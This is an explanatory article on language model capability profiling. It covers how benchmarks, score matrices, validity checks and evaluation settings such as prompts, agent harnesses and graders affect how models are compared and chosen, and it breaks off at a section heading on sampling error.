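# Language model profiling: choosing a model from its results across many tasks

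## What a capability profile is

Language model profiling means testing a language model on many kinds of task and summarising the results as a set of numbers, called a capability profile, that shows where the model is strong and weak. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text; GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen are families of them. People use profiles mainly to predict how a model will do on a task it hasn't been tested on, so they can choose between models without running all of them on that task.

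The need for a capability profile arises when a company wants a model for a particular job, such as answering support tickets or finding clauses in contracts, and dozens of models could plausibly do it. The dependable way to choose would be to collect a few hundred real examples, have someone write the right answer to each, and count how many each model gets right. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) singles out the written answers as expensive. It also points out that model rankings change across tasks, domains and languages, so a test that someone else ran for another purpose may not show which model is best for this job. Running the models costs money too. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) on eight sets of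 tasks at roughly $800, so testing ten would cost about $8,000.

According to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), by Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues at the software company EPAM Systems, most teams choose a model by reading public rankings and trusting vendors' claims. A ranking shows how good a model is in general, but an engineer wants to know how good it is for one job, in one system, at one price. A profile is an attempt to answer that question, mostly from evidence that other people have already gathered.

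### The terms, and an example

An *item* is one question or task. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and a *battery* is a collection of benchmarks chosen to run together. A *score matrix* is a table of the results, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. A single row is the simplest kind of capability profile. The *target task* is the new job someone has to choose a model for, and the matrix has no column for it yet.

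Here is an invented score matrix, in percentages of items right:

| Model | Reading long documents | Translation | Arithmetic | Fixing code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 60 | 55 | 70 |

Suppose a buyer needs a model to find the termination clauses in supplier contracts. If they look only at the last column, they see a tie and choose model A because it costs a little less. They miss that model A is 25 points worse at reading long documents.

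The example is contrived, and real models are rarely such neat opposites. But price is a poor guide to a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. *Trust by Design* (2026) reports that more expensive models score higher on average, with diminishing gains, but that models at similar prices have substantially different profiles. Profiles also matter to someone who already has model A and wants to add another. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026), a report by the vendor SinapisAI, points out that a model with a high average may largely duplicate strengths the collection already has, while a specialist might add one it lacks.

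### Where the idea came from

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) published an early profile of this sort in *oLMpics*. They wrote eight small tests, called probes, to find out what kinds of reasoning a language model learns from training on ordinary text, and gave them to five models from two families, BERT and RoBERTa. The two families share an architecture, but RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much data.

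In one probe, the model had to fill a blank with "younger" or "older" in a sentence comparing two people's ages. Without any extra training, the large RoBERTa model got 98% right, while the large BERT model got 50%, the same as guessing. RoBERTa also did better at comparing the sizes of objects, by 84% to 52%. But BERT did better at naming the category that two things share (a ferry and a floatplane are both vehicles), by 53% to 45%, where guessing would get 33%. Judging RoBERTa the better model would fit the first two results but not the third, although the margin there was small. On half of the probes, every model did badly.

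These models are long obsolete, but the format has lasted. Much larger collections followed, including BIG-bench, which has hundreds of tasks contributed by volunteers, and HELM, a Stanford project. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports HELM results for 30 models tested under the same conditions. The project was motivated partly by the fact that the score matrix was mostly empty. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9% of its core tests, and some prominent models had no tests in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96.0%.

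To fill in the missing results, HELM used about 19,500 GPU hours for the open models (a GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) and spent $38,001 on fees for the commercial ones. One model with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, used 4,200 GPU hours, or nearly half a year on one processor. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) cite that figure in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* to explain why so many researchers now look for ways to evaluate models with less testing.

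Agents have made evaluation more expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark on which models spend an average of 94 minutes per task, estimates the cost of one full run at about $285 for the cheapest model and $30,581 for the strongest, GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figure is four-fifths of what HELM spent on fees in total. Hardly any buyer can afford to fill in a large score matrix at such prices, so much of the later work on profiling studies how few measurements a profile needs.

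### Performance and ability

A score of 70% depends on both the model and the questions, so the same model will score lower on harder questions. Ability is supposed to belong to the model alone. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) explains the difference with mazes. A tester can report how a system performed on the test mazes, or report its maze-solving ability, which should stay the same if the mix of easy and hard mazes changes. Nobody can observe the ability, so the tester has to infer it from performance on varied mazes, and needs some account of what makes a maze hard.

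Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tested Llama-3.1-405B on about 3,800 items that chiefly needed knowledge of natural science, each with a difficulty rating. The model got 62% of them right. If a tester repeats the 699 hardest items 500 times, accuracy drops below 40%, even though the model is the same. Its ability, which they define as the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time, stays at 4.3.

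This steadiness depends on the difficulty ratings. If they are wrong, the ability estimate will be consistently wrong too. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what being capable means, usually without stating it. They show that reported performance can depend strongly on such assumptions.

Failure is also weaker evidence than success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts one philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model can have the capability and still fail because of how the tester worded the question, a limitation Talmor and colleagues noted in their own probes.

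Both kinds of number are called profiles, so it helps to check which kind a chart shows. Zhou and colleagues observe that the radial charts common in AI papers plot average accuracies. The shape of such a chart therefore depends partly on how hard the questions in each category were, and a low score may reflect a weak model or a difficult benchmark.

### The statistics used to judge a profile

Researchers use a few standard statistics to report how accurate their predictions were, and a method can score well on one and poorly on another.

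*Correlation* measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where the plotted points lie exactly on a falling line, through 0, where they have no straight-line relation, to 1, where they lie exactly on a rising line. If models that do well at arithmetic also tend to do well at fixing code, those two columns of the score matrix have a positive correlation, and an arithmetic score helps estimate a missing coding score. The correlation depends on which models are included, though. A mixture of tiny and enormous models can produce a high correlation because the enormous ones are better at both tasks, which is little help for choosing between three enormous ones.

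*Variance explained* is the share of the spread in scores that a set of predictions accounts for. Predicting the average score for every model explains 0%, and perfect predictions explain 100%. When the predictions come from a single straight line, variance explained equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 explains only 49%. On new data, the figure can be negative if the predictions are less accurate than the average.

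*Median absolute error* is easier to use because it is in the same units as the score. It is the middle value of the gaps between predicted and actual scores, regardless of whether each prediction was too high or too low. Five predictions that miss by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 30 points have a median error of 3 points and a mean error of 8. The median would still be 3 if the largest miss were 5 points, so it can hide a large error for one model. Zhang and colleagues report the mean gap instead.

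Two more statistics apply when a predictor estimates the chance that a model will get a particular question right. *AUROC* is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted chances match the actual results. When a well-calibrated predictor gives questions an 80% chance, the model gets about 80% of them right.

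A predictor can be well calibrated without being able to tell which questions a model will miss. DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Someone who gives the model a 79.8% chance on every AIME question will be well calibrated on that benchmark, but their AUROC will be 0.5 because every question gets the same score. Zhou and colleagues make this point about averages in general, though they concede that an average does carry over to some extent when the choice is between whole systems. A profile therefore has to predict better than the plain average, not just better than chance.

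### What has to hold for a profile to work

To predict from a profile, we compare what the model can do with what the task needs. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) contrasts this with the usual practice of hoping that average performance will hold on new tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes success as predictable from a system's level of capability and the demands of the item. The quality of the comparison depends on three assumptions.

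The scores have to reflect the model's own abilities. One of the *oLMpics* probes asked for a word such as "never" or "always" in sentences like "A chicken ___ has horns". Guessing among the five possible answers would score 20%, and the best model scored 57% after some extra training on the task. Talmor and colleagues gave the same extra training to a simple baseline without the models' earlier language training, and it scored 56%. The best model's score therefore came almost entirely from the extra training and was not evidence of an ability it already had.

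The target task also has to need the abilities that the profile covers, and a task's label is a poor guide to which abilities it needs. The journal version of *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that are all labelled as reasoning. Some of the gap comes from differences in difficulty. But the 59.1% is from GPQA, which requires less reasoning and much more knowledge of natural and applied science than the benchmark on which the model scored 61.8%. A buyer who labels the target task "reasoning" and compares models only on their reasoning scores could similarly overlook other abilities the task needs.

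Finally, the link between ability and success has to hold on the new task, and it can fail even between tasks that seem to require the same skill. RoBERTa compared ages with 98% accuracy when they were between 15 and 105, but failed badly outside that range. It also compared people by year of birth with 76% accuracy. When Talmor and colleagues put numbers that looked like ages into the birth-year sentence, accuracy fell to 12%, far below guessing, because the model went by the size of the numbers and ignored the sentence around them. On picking out the oldest of three people, it scored 29%, while guessing would score 33%.

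In current systems too, a gain in one setting doesn't guarantee a gain in another, even on the same task. Grynets and colleagues made one change to the configuration of a system that sorts users' requests by intent. The change raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 on a second and had no effect on a third.

### Profiling a model from the inside

Some researchers use "profiling" to mean measuring a model's internal activity. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) computes three such measures from generic prompts, without an answer key. One is the lowest uncertainty the model reaches about the next piece of text. The other two describe how widely its internal activity spreads across the available dimensions. The paper tests eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and finds that models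 with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in their internal activity.

It is less clear whether those differences help anyone choose a model. The correlations between the three measures and three well-known benchmarks ranged from −0.75 to −0.32, and with only eight models, just one of the nine was statistically significant. The uncertainty measure had a correlation of −0.80 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, an independent test of how often models give false answers, but this shrank to −0.29 after adjustment for model size. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because bigger models are both more confident and more accurate. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to benchmarks. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers don't have if the model is sold only through an online interface, whereas an ordinary capability profile needs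 only the model's answers.

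## Choosing the tasks for the battery

A profile can only show that two models differ if the battery contains tasks on which they differ. Someone who needs a translator will learn little from a battery of arithmetic and coding benchmarks. Most buyers rely on published scores for tasks that someone else chose, so they need to know what the common batteries include and what they leave out.

### The classic kinds of task

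Researchers built most of the classic benchmarks between 2018 and 2022, and sorted them by the kind of thinking they hoped to test. These invented items follow the formats of six well-known ones:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Sample item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic and logical reasoning | A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? | 22 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | Where would you leave a wet umbrella? Stand, bookshelf, fridge, bed or oven | Stand |
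| HellaSwag | Common sense | A man pours batter into a hot pan. Which of four sentences comes next? | He waits for bubbles and flips the pancake |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | The suitcase didn't fit in the locker because the ___ was too small. Suitcase or locker | Locker |
| Last-letter concatenation | Symbolic manipulation | Join the last letters of "Maria Lopez" | az |
| Coin flip | Symbolic manipulation | A coin is heads up. Ana flips it. Ben does not. Is it still heads up? | No |

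The arithmetic in GSM8K is easy, but the model has to work out which calculations to do and in what order, so researchers count it as a test of reasoning. The two symbolic tasks come from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which studied what happens when a model writes out its working. The tasks require almost no knowledge, and a tester can make them harder by adding more names or more flips.

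The answer format affects how to read a score. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim et al., 2025) lists five options per question for CommonsenseQA, four for HellaSwag and two for WinoGrande, while GSM8K requires the model to produce a number. Guessing therefore scores 20% on CommonsenseQA, 25% on HellaSwag, 50% on WinoGrande and almost nothing on GSM8K, so a score of 55% is poor on WinoGrande but respectable on GSM8K.

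### How benchmarks wear out

BIG-bench (2022), one of the first big batteries, has 204 tasks from 450 contributors, and its coverage depends on what they chose to submit. HELM began from a list of what a battery should cover. Its first version had 42 sets of test cases, including a core of 16 that every model took, and it scored models on calibration, fairness and efficiency as well as accuracy. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face opened in 2023, ranked thousands of downloadable models on only six benchmarks, including GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

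A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. All six classic benchmarks in the table are saturated or close to it for leading models, at least in their original forms. Even a fairly small model from early 2025, with 14 billion parameters, scored 90.5% on GSM8K in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks on its leaderboard in 2024 and closed the leaderboard in 2025.

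BIG-bench also became too easy for leading models, in stages. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues made BIG-Bench Hard from the 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. Within about two years, leading models had near-perfect scores on many of those too. Researchers at Google DeepMind then replaced each of the 23 with a harder task of a similar kind. On the resulting BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025), the best general-purpose model of the time averaged 9.8%, and the best model trained specifically for reasoning averaged 44.8%. Those results are nearly two years old, so a buyer can learn little from them about today's models.

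The cycle is now much faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes a widely watched battery called the Intelligence Index. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the company had removed three standard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. In June, the company dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the same reason. Artificial Analysis has now dropped five of the nine benchmarks in the June version and replaced the other four with harder or revised editions. A buyer who compares a profile from June with one from December is comparing results from two different batteries with the same name.

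### The batteries in use in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the contents of the current index, version 5.0.1. It has four categories with equal weight:

| Category | Benchmark | Items | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 15% | Produce spreadsheets, memos and presentations from a project's files |
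| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | Carry out office workflows across simulated business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | Change real open-source software well enough for a maintainer to accept it |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | Complete technical jobs by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 15% | Carry out research workflows by typing commands |
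| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 15% | Recall facts, and hold back when unsure |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | Answer expert-level academic questions |

Most tasks in the Artificial Analysis index are jobs with many steps, which is the biggest change from the classic benchmarks. Benchmarks in which the model uses tools carry 70% of the weight. The index is mainly in English, and Artificial Analysis reports multilingual ability separately, so a buyer who needs a model for translation would have to look beyond the headline number.

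The four category scores make a small capability profile. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, with a total of 26.0. The categories differ in difficulty and even in units, so these scores don't show that the model is three times as good at knowledge work as at science. The AA-Briefcase score, for example, comes from a rating of head-to-head comparisons, which Artificial Analysis converts so that one reference model gets exactly 25 out of 100. The scores are useful for comparing Mistral Large 4 with other models within each category.

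Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a larger and looser collection, with 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from other people's leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14. The last group includes the older benchmarks GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BIG-Bench Hard. These are still useful because Epoch AI compares models released since 2023, and many of the early ones were never tested on current benchmarks. But the score matrix has large gaps. Epoch AI includes any model with at least four scores, so two models may have no benchmark in common.

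The headline results for a new model now tend to come from coding and agentic benchmarks. For Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Artificial Analysis led with AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA has 220 tasks drawn from 44 occupations, and a panel of models judges which of two submissions is better. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* also lists APEX-Agents, which covers long tasks in professional services, and EnterpriseOps-Gym, which covers company workflows across eight business areas. Epoch AI's collection adds SWE-bench Verified, where the model fixes real bugs, and OSWorld, where it operates a computer. Many of these tasks are much closer to paid work than school word problems are, though "agentic" covers jobs as different as tracing a server failure and drafting a legal memo.

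### What a benchmark's name tells you

Zhou and colleagues checked whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. They had a language model rate every item from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Most of the scales cover demand for an ability or a kind of knowledge. The 16,108 rated items form a battery called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

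A benchmark counted as measuring an ability if its items' ratings averaged at least 2 and had a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of at least 1. The first condition ensures that the items require the ability. The second ensures a mix of easier and harder items, which is needed to locate a model's limit from its score.

Fourteen of the 20 benchmarks measured at least one thing by this rule. The ADeLe Team, in an essay urging others to adopt the method, give each of the 14 a validity percentage. They don't define it, but all 14 figures fit one calculation: count the abilities that are both claimed and measured, and divide by the number that are claimed, measured or both. These are six of the 14:

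| Benchmark | Claimed and measured | Claimed, not measured | Measured, not claimed | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Applied science, natural science | Formal science, social science, critical thinking | None | 40% |
| OmniMath | Abstraction, logical reasoning | Formal science, quantitative reasoning | Attention, identifying relevant information | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro | Applied science | Four other kinds of knowledge, reasoning | None | 17% |
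| LSAT | None | Verbal comprehension, abstraction, critical thinking, logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge, social science | 0% |
| MedCalcBench | None | Formal science, natural science, quantitative reasoning | Attention | 0% |
| TimeQA | None | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge | 0% |

SciBench gets 40%, the highest figure of the 14, because two of its five abilities are in the first column. Nine of the benchmarks get 0%. MedCalcBench shows how this can happen. It was designed to test medical calculation, but by these ratings the demand that varies enough to count is attention, the ability to find the right details in the material. A hospital that chose a model by its MedCalcBench score might therefore be choosing the one that is best at finding details.

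A benchmark with a validity of 0% can still be useful, and its items may still require the claimed ability. A set of equally hard logic puzzles would fail on logic because the ratings wouldn't vary. A broad benchmark can fail for a different reason. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, and its history questions probably lower the average demand for natural science. Someone who wants to test knowledge of physics could still use its physics questions.

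The percentages also depend on several judgement calls. Zhou and colleagues chose the cut-offs and translated the designers' claims into their own scales, turning OmniMath's single claim of olympiad-level mathematical reasoning into four abilities. The samples also vary in size. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 5,631 questions from MMLU-Pro but only 33 from Data Analysis, another benchmark with 0%. The finding that names are unreliable doesn't depend on any one of these figures, but the percentages are too rough to rank one benchmark above another because it has 33% and the other has 17%.

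### Disabling parts of a model to see which scores fall

Kim and colleagues studied the same problem by looking inside the model. If a benchmark needs deductive reasoning, damaging the parts of a model used for it should lower the model's score on that benchmark.

Kim and colleagues defined ten abilities and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten human experts who checked a sample matched the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time. For each ability, the researchers estimated how much each of a model's parameters contributed to answering the questions, and set the top 1.024% to zero. They counted only parameters in the layers that process each piece of text separately, because damaging the other layers left the model incoherent. They ran the ten resulting damaged copies of the model on ten well-known benchmarks.

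They measure impact as the drop in score divided by how far the undamaged model scored above guessing. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, got 77.3% on GSM8K, where guessing scores zero. With its quantitative-reasoning parameters disabled, it got 74.2%, so the impact is 3.1 divided by 77.3, or about 4%. With the parameters for recalling details from a passage disabled, it got 73.5%, an impact of about 5%, so its score on this well-known arithmetic benchmark depended slightly more on recall than on quantitative reasoning.

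Every benchmark drew on several abilities. GSM8K depended most on stored knowledge and on understanding how the things in a passage relate to each other. The logic benchmark LogiQA depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only modestly on deduction. CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open had very different profiles, though people often group them together as tests of knowledge. The same model scored 77.1% on CommonsenseQA and 17.9% on NQ-Open, partly because only CommonsenseQA is multiple choice. The two coding benchmarks were sensitive to the widest range of damage. Kim and colleagues conclude that coding needs many abilities at once, though another reason may be that one small mistake can make a program fail.

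On LogiQA and WinoGrande, disabling certain abilities raised the score by one or two percentage points. Kim and colleagues suggest that irrelevant abilities can mislead a model, but changes this small could also be due to chance.

A more basic doubt is whether the method isolates one ability at a time. Disabling the quantitative-reasoning parameters cut Llama's score on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6%. That is an impact of about 24%, six times the impact on GSM8K's math problems. Factual questions are unlikely to need six times as much quantitative reasoning as math problems, so the disabled parameters probably affect other abilities as well.

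The experiment also covers only three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Profiles of the same benchmark from two different models had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical, so the profile depends partly on the model. Kim and colleagues warn against using their test questions to rank commercial systems without further validation.

The two methods can be compared directly on LogiQA, because ADeLe includes 408 of its questions under the name Civil Service Examination. Both methods indicate that logic isn't the main thing LogiQA measures. But Zhou and colleagues find that it measures knowledge of applied and social science, while in Kim and colleagues' experiment the model did slightly better on LogiQA with its stored knowledge disabled. Together, the studies are good evidence that the benchmark's name is an unreliable guide to what it measures, but much weaker evidence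 about what it mainly does measure. A buyer can also read a few dozen of the questions as a further check, which doesn't take long.

### Criteria for a choice

The most useful benchmark for a buyer is usually the one whose items look most like the target task. The buyer in the earlier example, who needs to find termination clauses in supplier contracts, could start with GDP.pdf, which tests reading of long professional documents, and Harvey LAB-AA, which has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Of the two, only GDP.pdf is in the Intelligence Index. A bank that wants to automate customer support might look at τ³-Banking, which simulates that work. Artificial Analysis has retired it from the index, but a retired benchmark is still informative if the shortlisted models score differently on it.

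Room above the best models' scores matters most to people choosing among those models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that model's scores on three generations of a reasoning-puzzle benchmark as 97.5%, 90.4% and 30.2%. Only the third leaves much room for a better model to stand out. To make the hard subset of CritPt, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. This helps to separate those seven, but someone comparing small, cheap models may find that they all score close to zero on the subset, and would learn more from the removed problems.

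Including tasks of varied difficulty protects against both problems. The 14-billion-parameter model that did so well on GSM8K got only 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, an olympiad benchmark. A buyer who saw only the GSM8K score would overestimate the model's mathematical ability, and one who saw only the OlymMATH score would underestimate it. Adding the easy half of OlymMATH lets the buyer see roughly at what difficulty the model starts to fail.

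A low top score doesn't always mean there is room for improvement. Epoch AI reports that 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had errors, so even a perfect mathematician would have fallen far short of 100%. Strict scoring can have a similar effect. The best model in September got 33.2% on GDP.pdf, where an answer counts only if it meets all of about 13 criteria. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 13 only about 25% of the time. Such a model might be good enough for a job in which a person checks the output.

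Coverage is harder to judge, because popular benchmarks tend to test the same things. In the preprint of their study, Zhou and colleagues report that most of the 20 benchmarks place no demand on spatial reasoning or on understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. Only around 300 of the 16,108 items were usable for estimating the demand on understanding others. A battery could include all 20 benchmarks and still reveal almost nothing about a weakness that would matter a great deal in a negotiation or a complaint. Adding a benchmark on social understanding might help, but adding another on reasoning wouldn't. Algorithms can use past results to pick a small, varied set of benchmarks, but they can only choose from existing ones.

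Cost limits the choice of tasks. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis put the cost of running its whole index at about $500 to $4,800 for the models it was comparing. By June, the average cost of one task ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, about 80 times as much. Benchmark makers keep agentic tests affordable partly by making them short. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so solving one more raises a model's score by 1.5 percentage points, and a gap of two or three points between models may reflect a difference of only a couple of tasks.

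## Making the scores comparable

Differences in testing can also give two models different scores. Even a single model can have two published scores on the same benchmark, as LLaMA 65B does with 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to the evaluation software, which sends questions to the model and marks the answers.

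This problem affects any score matrix filled from several sources. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) assembled such a matrix from public scores in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They cite earlier work that found that repeated runs of the same test usually differ by 1 to 3 points, and that a change of evaluation software can shift a score by more than 5 points.

### Prompts and answer extraction

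The software has to find the final answer in the model's response. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one set of responses from the small model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 GSM8K questions and marked them in three ways. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.4%. Taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9%. Looking for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because this rule sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

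The limit on response length also affects the score. With a limit of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the same model scored 51.6%, and the software cut off 59% of its responses. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%.

Such faults affect some models more than others, so they can change a ranking. In *AuditKIT* (2026), three models labelled 100 short texts as positive or negative and scored 93%, 90% and 58%. The third model became competitive once *AuditKIT* extracted the labels from its longer answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark that cut off every response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its reasoning before it answers, and correcting the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. Most effects in the paper's audit of eight benchmarks were far smaller. Among the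 affected models, the median effect of changing the extraction method was 1.3 points.

Researchers disagree about how much the wording of the prompt matters. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in well-known benchmarks without changing the right answers, and found that a single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. But in *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and concluded that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid marking, which rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

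Separating typos from paraphrases makes the two findings easier to reconcile. In the *Brittlebench* tests, the most harmful typos and spacing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the most harmful paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, scored 5.7 points lower with paraphrases, so rewording isn't always harmless. The typo results may matter more to a buyer, since customers' messages contain typos, which are rare in benchmark questions.

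Worked examples in the prompt can have a larger effect. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The remedy for all these problems is to use one prompt and one extraction rule for every model, then read a few dozen of the responses marked wrong. Cut-off responses and misread answers are usually obvious.

### Reasoning effort, temperature and hosting

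Many models let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. Published scores often come from the highest effort setting, which costs more and takes longer. Epoch AI keeps each model's best score on each benchmark across effort settings and hosting companies. This makes sense for tracking the limits of AI, but a model's row in its matrix may combine settings that a buyer would never use together. Scores at the effort level a buyer intends to pay for are more useful for choosing a model.

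Higher effort doesn't always bring a higher score. In *Query Your Way Out* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, GPT-5 scored 33.3% on low effort, 38.3% on medium and 34.6% on high. The paper treats this as a real peak at medium effort, but with only 120 items the differences could easily be due to chance.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, seems to matter less. *GYROval* (2026) found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended settings for any of eleven models, although it tests cultural values, not accuracy. Testers can't always match temperatures, because some models, such as OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models, accept only a temperature of 1 (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026). Using the vendor's recommended setting and averaging several runs is usually enough.

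The company hosting an open model can matter more than either setting. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes hosts that returned errors, empty responses or truncated responses. Even without such faults, the software that runs the model can change its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on four benchmarks, using up to six of these programs. One model's GSM8K score ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%, but the median gap across the 20 model-benchmark pairs was only 3.3 points. A buyer should test an open model through the host they plan to use.

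### Tools and agent software

On agentic benchmarks, the model works through a program that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when to stop. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the same agent software. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, rose to 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that this gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

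Changing the agent software can raise one model's score and lower another's, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it. When *UniACE* (2026) moved models to a shared framework, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on a database test, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 11.1 to 35.5 points on three parts of the agent benchmark τ²-bench.

Computing resources also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that removing the limits on memory and processing power raised a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, and some from solutions that needed more memory. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

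Epoch AI suggests comparing models by running them all in the same standard agent software, such as mini-SWE-agent, and using a leading product such as Claude Code to find out the most a model can do. A buyer who has already chosen agent software should test the models in it.

### Grading models and benchmark versions

Some benchmarks use a second model to grade the answers. Grynets and colleagues found that one such judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items when they repeated the grading, even at temperature 0. The total score may move much less, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, but the verdict on any one answer is unreliable. Judges also tend to give higher scores to their own writing, so Grynets and colleagues recommend using a judge from a different model family when comparing vendors. The same version of the same judge should grade every model, and a person should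 check a sample of its verdicts.

Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of a benchmark and the same set of items, which the benchmark's name doesn't guarantee. OpenAI tested two of its models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. SecBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, has 47,910 questions according to its designers, but Berriche and colleagues could use only the 661 that were public, multiple choice and in English.

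### Who reports the score

Developers have an incentive to report flattering scores. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found no significant differences from the published scores. Developers had reported seven of the published scores, and six of these were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Developers' scores may therefore be slightly inflated, but there is no sign of serious inflation.

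However, GPQA Diamond is simple to run, and agreement elsewhere is worse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 public results. It found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Such checks are rarely possible, because 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations had results from only one party.

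Missing settings make the differences hard to explain. The response limit was absent from 95.6% of the results and the temperature from 93.9%. Independent testers documented their settings slightly better than developers did, which is a reason to prefer the independent scores when both exist.

### Sampling error

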